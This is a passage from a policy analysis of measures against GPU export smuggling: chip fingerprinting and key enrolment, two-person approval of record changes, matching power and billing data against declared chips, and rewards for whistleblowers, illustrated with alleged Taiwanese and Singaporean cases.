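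The added cost should be small, because the manufacturer already tests every chip. Server makers could also create a second, independent record at little cost. They switch on each GPU to test the finished server, so they could read its public key and send it to whoever runs the registry. A false entry made at the chip factory would then conflict with the server maker's record, and a smuggler would need help at both companies to hide it.

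Tee and Happel tested hardware fingerprints on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from a single measurement, and every time when they used the better of two. The manufacturer would have to measure each GPU before sale and store its responses to many challenges. One run took about 2.9 seconds, and the researchers used eight runs to register each challenge. Registering enough challenges to use a new one every week for five years would therefore take about 100 minutes per GPU, which is practical for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

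The stored fingerprints would give insiders something new to steal. They are the correct answers, so an employee who copied the list could help a smuggler answer for an absent GPU. A leaked list of public keys would be harmless, because nobody can use a public key to sign. The slowness of the measurement is another weakness, because an operator who made it run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

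Repair staff remain a risk even with factory enrolment, because every replacement GPU changes the record of what a server contains. Service technicians shouldn't be able to enrol replacements themselves. They could instead report the new serial number and return the old board, and the factory could supply the new GPU's key from its records.

### Two-person control of record changes

Under two-person control, one employee proposes a change and another has to approve it. This would apply to changes such as a new end user, a transfer between sites, the scrapping of a GPU or the release of a shipment that compliance staff have held. It stops a single operator from marking stolen GPUs as scrap, and a single executive from releasing an order.

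The work is manageable. A company with 136,000 GPUs would replace about 610 a year at the rate cited earlier, or around 12 a week, and a second person could check each replacement in a few minutes. Approving a new end user takes longer if the second person checks properly, and sales staff will complain about the delay.

The benefit depends on how independent the two people are. If one employee in fifty would accept a bribe, two employees chosen independently would both accept in only one case in 2,500. But colleagues in the same office aren't independent, especially if one of them chose the other.

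A control that relies on a second person to notice diversion can fail if that person responds by asking for money, as allegedly happened in Taiwan. According to 王, the Supermicro manager Wang hinted to his colleague Lin during the second delivery that he knew Lin's servers were going to China. Lin allegedly agreed to give him a share of the profits to keep the scheme from coming out.

More approvals don't necessarily help either. The scheme allegedly ran through five points in the supply chain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relayed a report by the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes. Supermicro and Nvidia both approved the order, but they relied on the same false report about a data center that didn't have enough electricity, so the second approval added no protection.

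The second person should therefore work for a different company, or at least in another country and under another manager. They should check the fact again instead of reading the first person's form. For a change of site, that could mean asking the new data center's electricity supplier about its capacity. The system should also keep the old entry and both names, so an investigator can later see who changed what.

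This still leaves a conspiracy large enough to include both people.

### Matching power and network use against declared chips

A data center needs about ten megawatts to run 1,000 eight-GPU servers, not counting cooling. The best time to compare that figure with the site's electricity contract is before the sale. That comparison could have stopped the order for Chief Telecom.

After delivery, a low reading is harder to interpret because idle servers use less power. The inspector can ask the operator to run every server at full load for an hour while somebody watches the meter. If the supposed 1,000 servers draw only six megawatts, about 400 are probably missing. The test is too coarse to detect a shortfall of ten servers, which the power used by cooling and other equipment can easily mask.

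Metering costs little because electricity companies already do it, although the operator would have to agree to share the figures. Faking the figures is also fairly cheap, because an operator could use electric heaters to draw the missing four megawatts. Running them all year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $3.5 million, roughly 3 percent of the cost of 400 servers at EarthMade's price. Power readings are therefore more useful when combined with signed replies, which heaters can't produce.

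The same comparison can help find hidden tenants. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer, based on its allocation logs, billing records and, where necessary, its power use. Suppose an operator with 1,000 GPUs bills its customers for 450,000 GPU-hours in a month, but its power use suggests about 650,000. The unexplained 200,000 GPU-hours equal about 278 GPUs running all month. The operator might be using them itself or might have left a customer out of its records. Network traffic could help tell the two apart, since an outside customer has to send data in and get results out.

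An operator that bills a front company for every hour of computing would pass this audit, because the electricity, traffic and invoices would all match. Only the customer's identity would be false. To find the real customer, an auditor has to trace who pays the front company.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Technical checks are weakest against a group of insiders who agree on a story, but a large group is more likely to include someone who will report the scheme. The August 2025 audit of Company-1 allegedly required about 100 people. If each had a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Many of them may not have known anything was illegal, which is a reason to advertise a reward in the languages that warehouse workers and technicians speak.

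Informants have already helped investigations. An anonymous tip started the Singapore fraud case, and a warehouse representative gave investigators the photographs and delivery orders that led them to the relabelled GPUs in New Jersey.

A reward would also compete with the money that smugglers offer for silence. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. BIS can seek twice the value of a transaction, which would be about $42 million for the 74 servers that reached China from Taiwan, and 10 percent of that is $4.2 million. An equal split of the $21.2 million that the fugitive Chen allegedly received would have given each of the eight people charged over the servers about $2.7 million. Chen probably kept much more than an equal share, so Wang might have made more money by reporting Lin.

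That calculation assumes BIS could collect the penalty. Hao Global had almost no assets, and many front companies have none. BIS could instead offer a fixed sum for each chip that investigators recover or trace, paid from a fund that pools penalties from all cases. At $2,000 per GPU, a tip about the 56 servers that Taiwan seized would have earned almost $900,000.

Rewards also bring false reports from people who hope to be paid or who dislike a colleague. Each report takes time to check, and BIS has few investigators. Serial numbers, photographs and delivery addresses would help it decide which reports to pursue, because an officer can compare them with the server maker's records before anyone travels.

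An informant also needs somebody outside the company to report to. A Supermicro employee who took suspicions about Company-1 to a senior sales executive might have been reporting them to Liaw. If the insiders who spoke to CBS News are right that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", people with evidence may also hesitate to send it there. If they could report to the Justice Department as well, no single official could bury a tip.

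Rewards for reporting are least effective against a scheme that needs only one or two people. A firmware engineer working alone has no colleague who can report him, so the chip maker has to depend on approvals and public records that stop anyone from signing alone.
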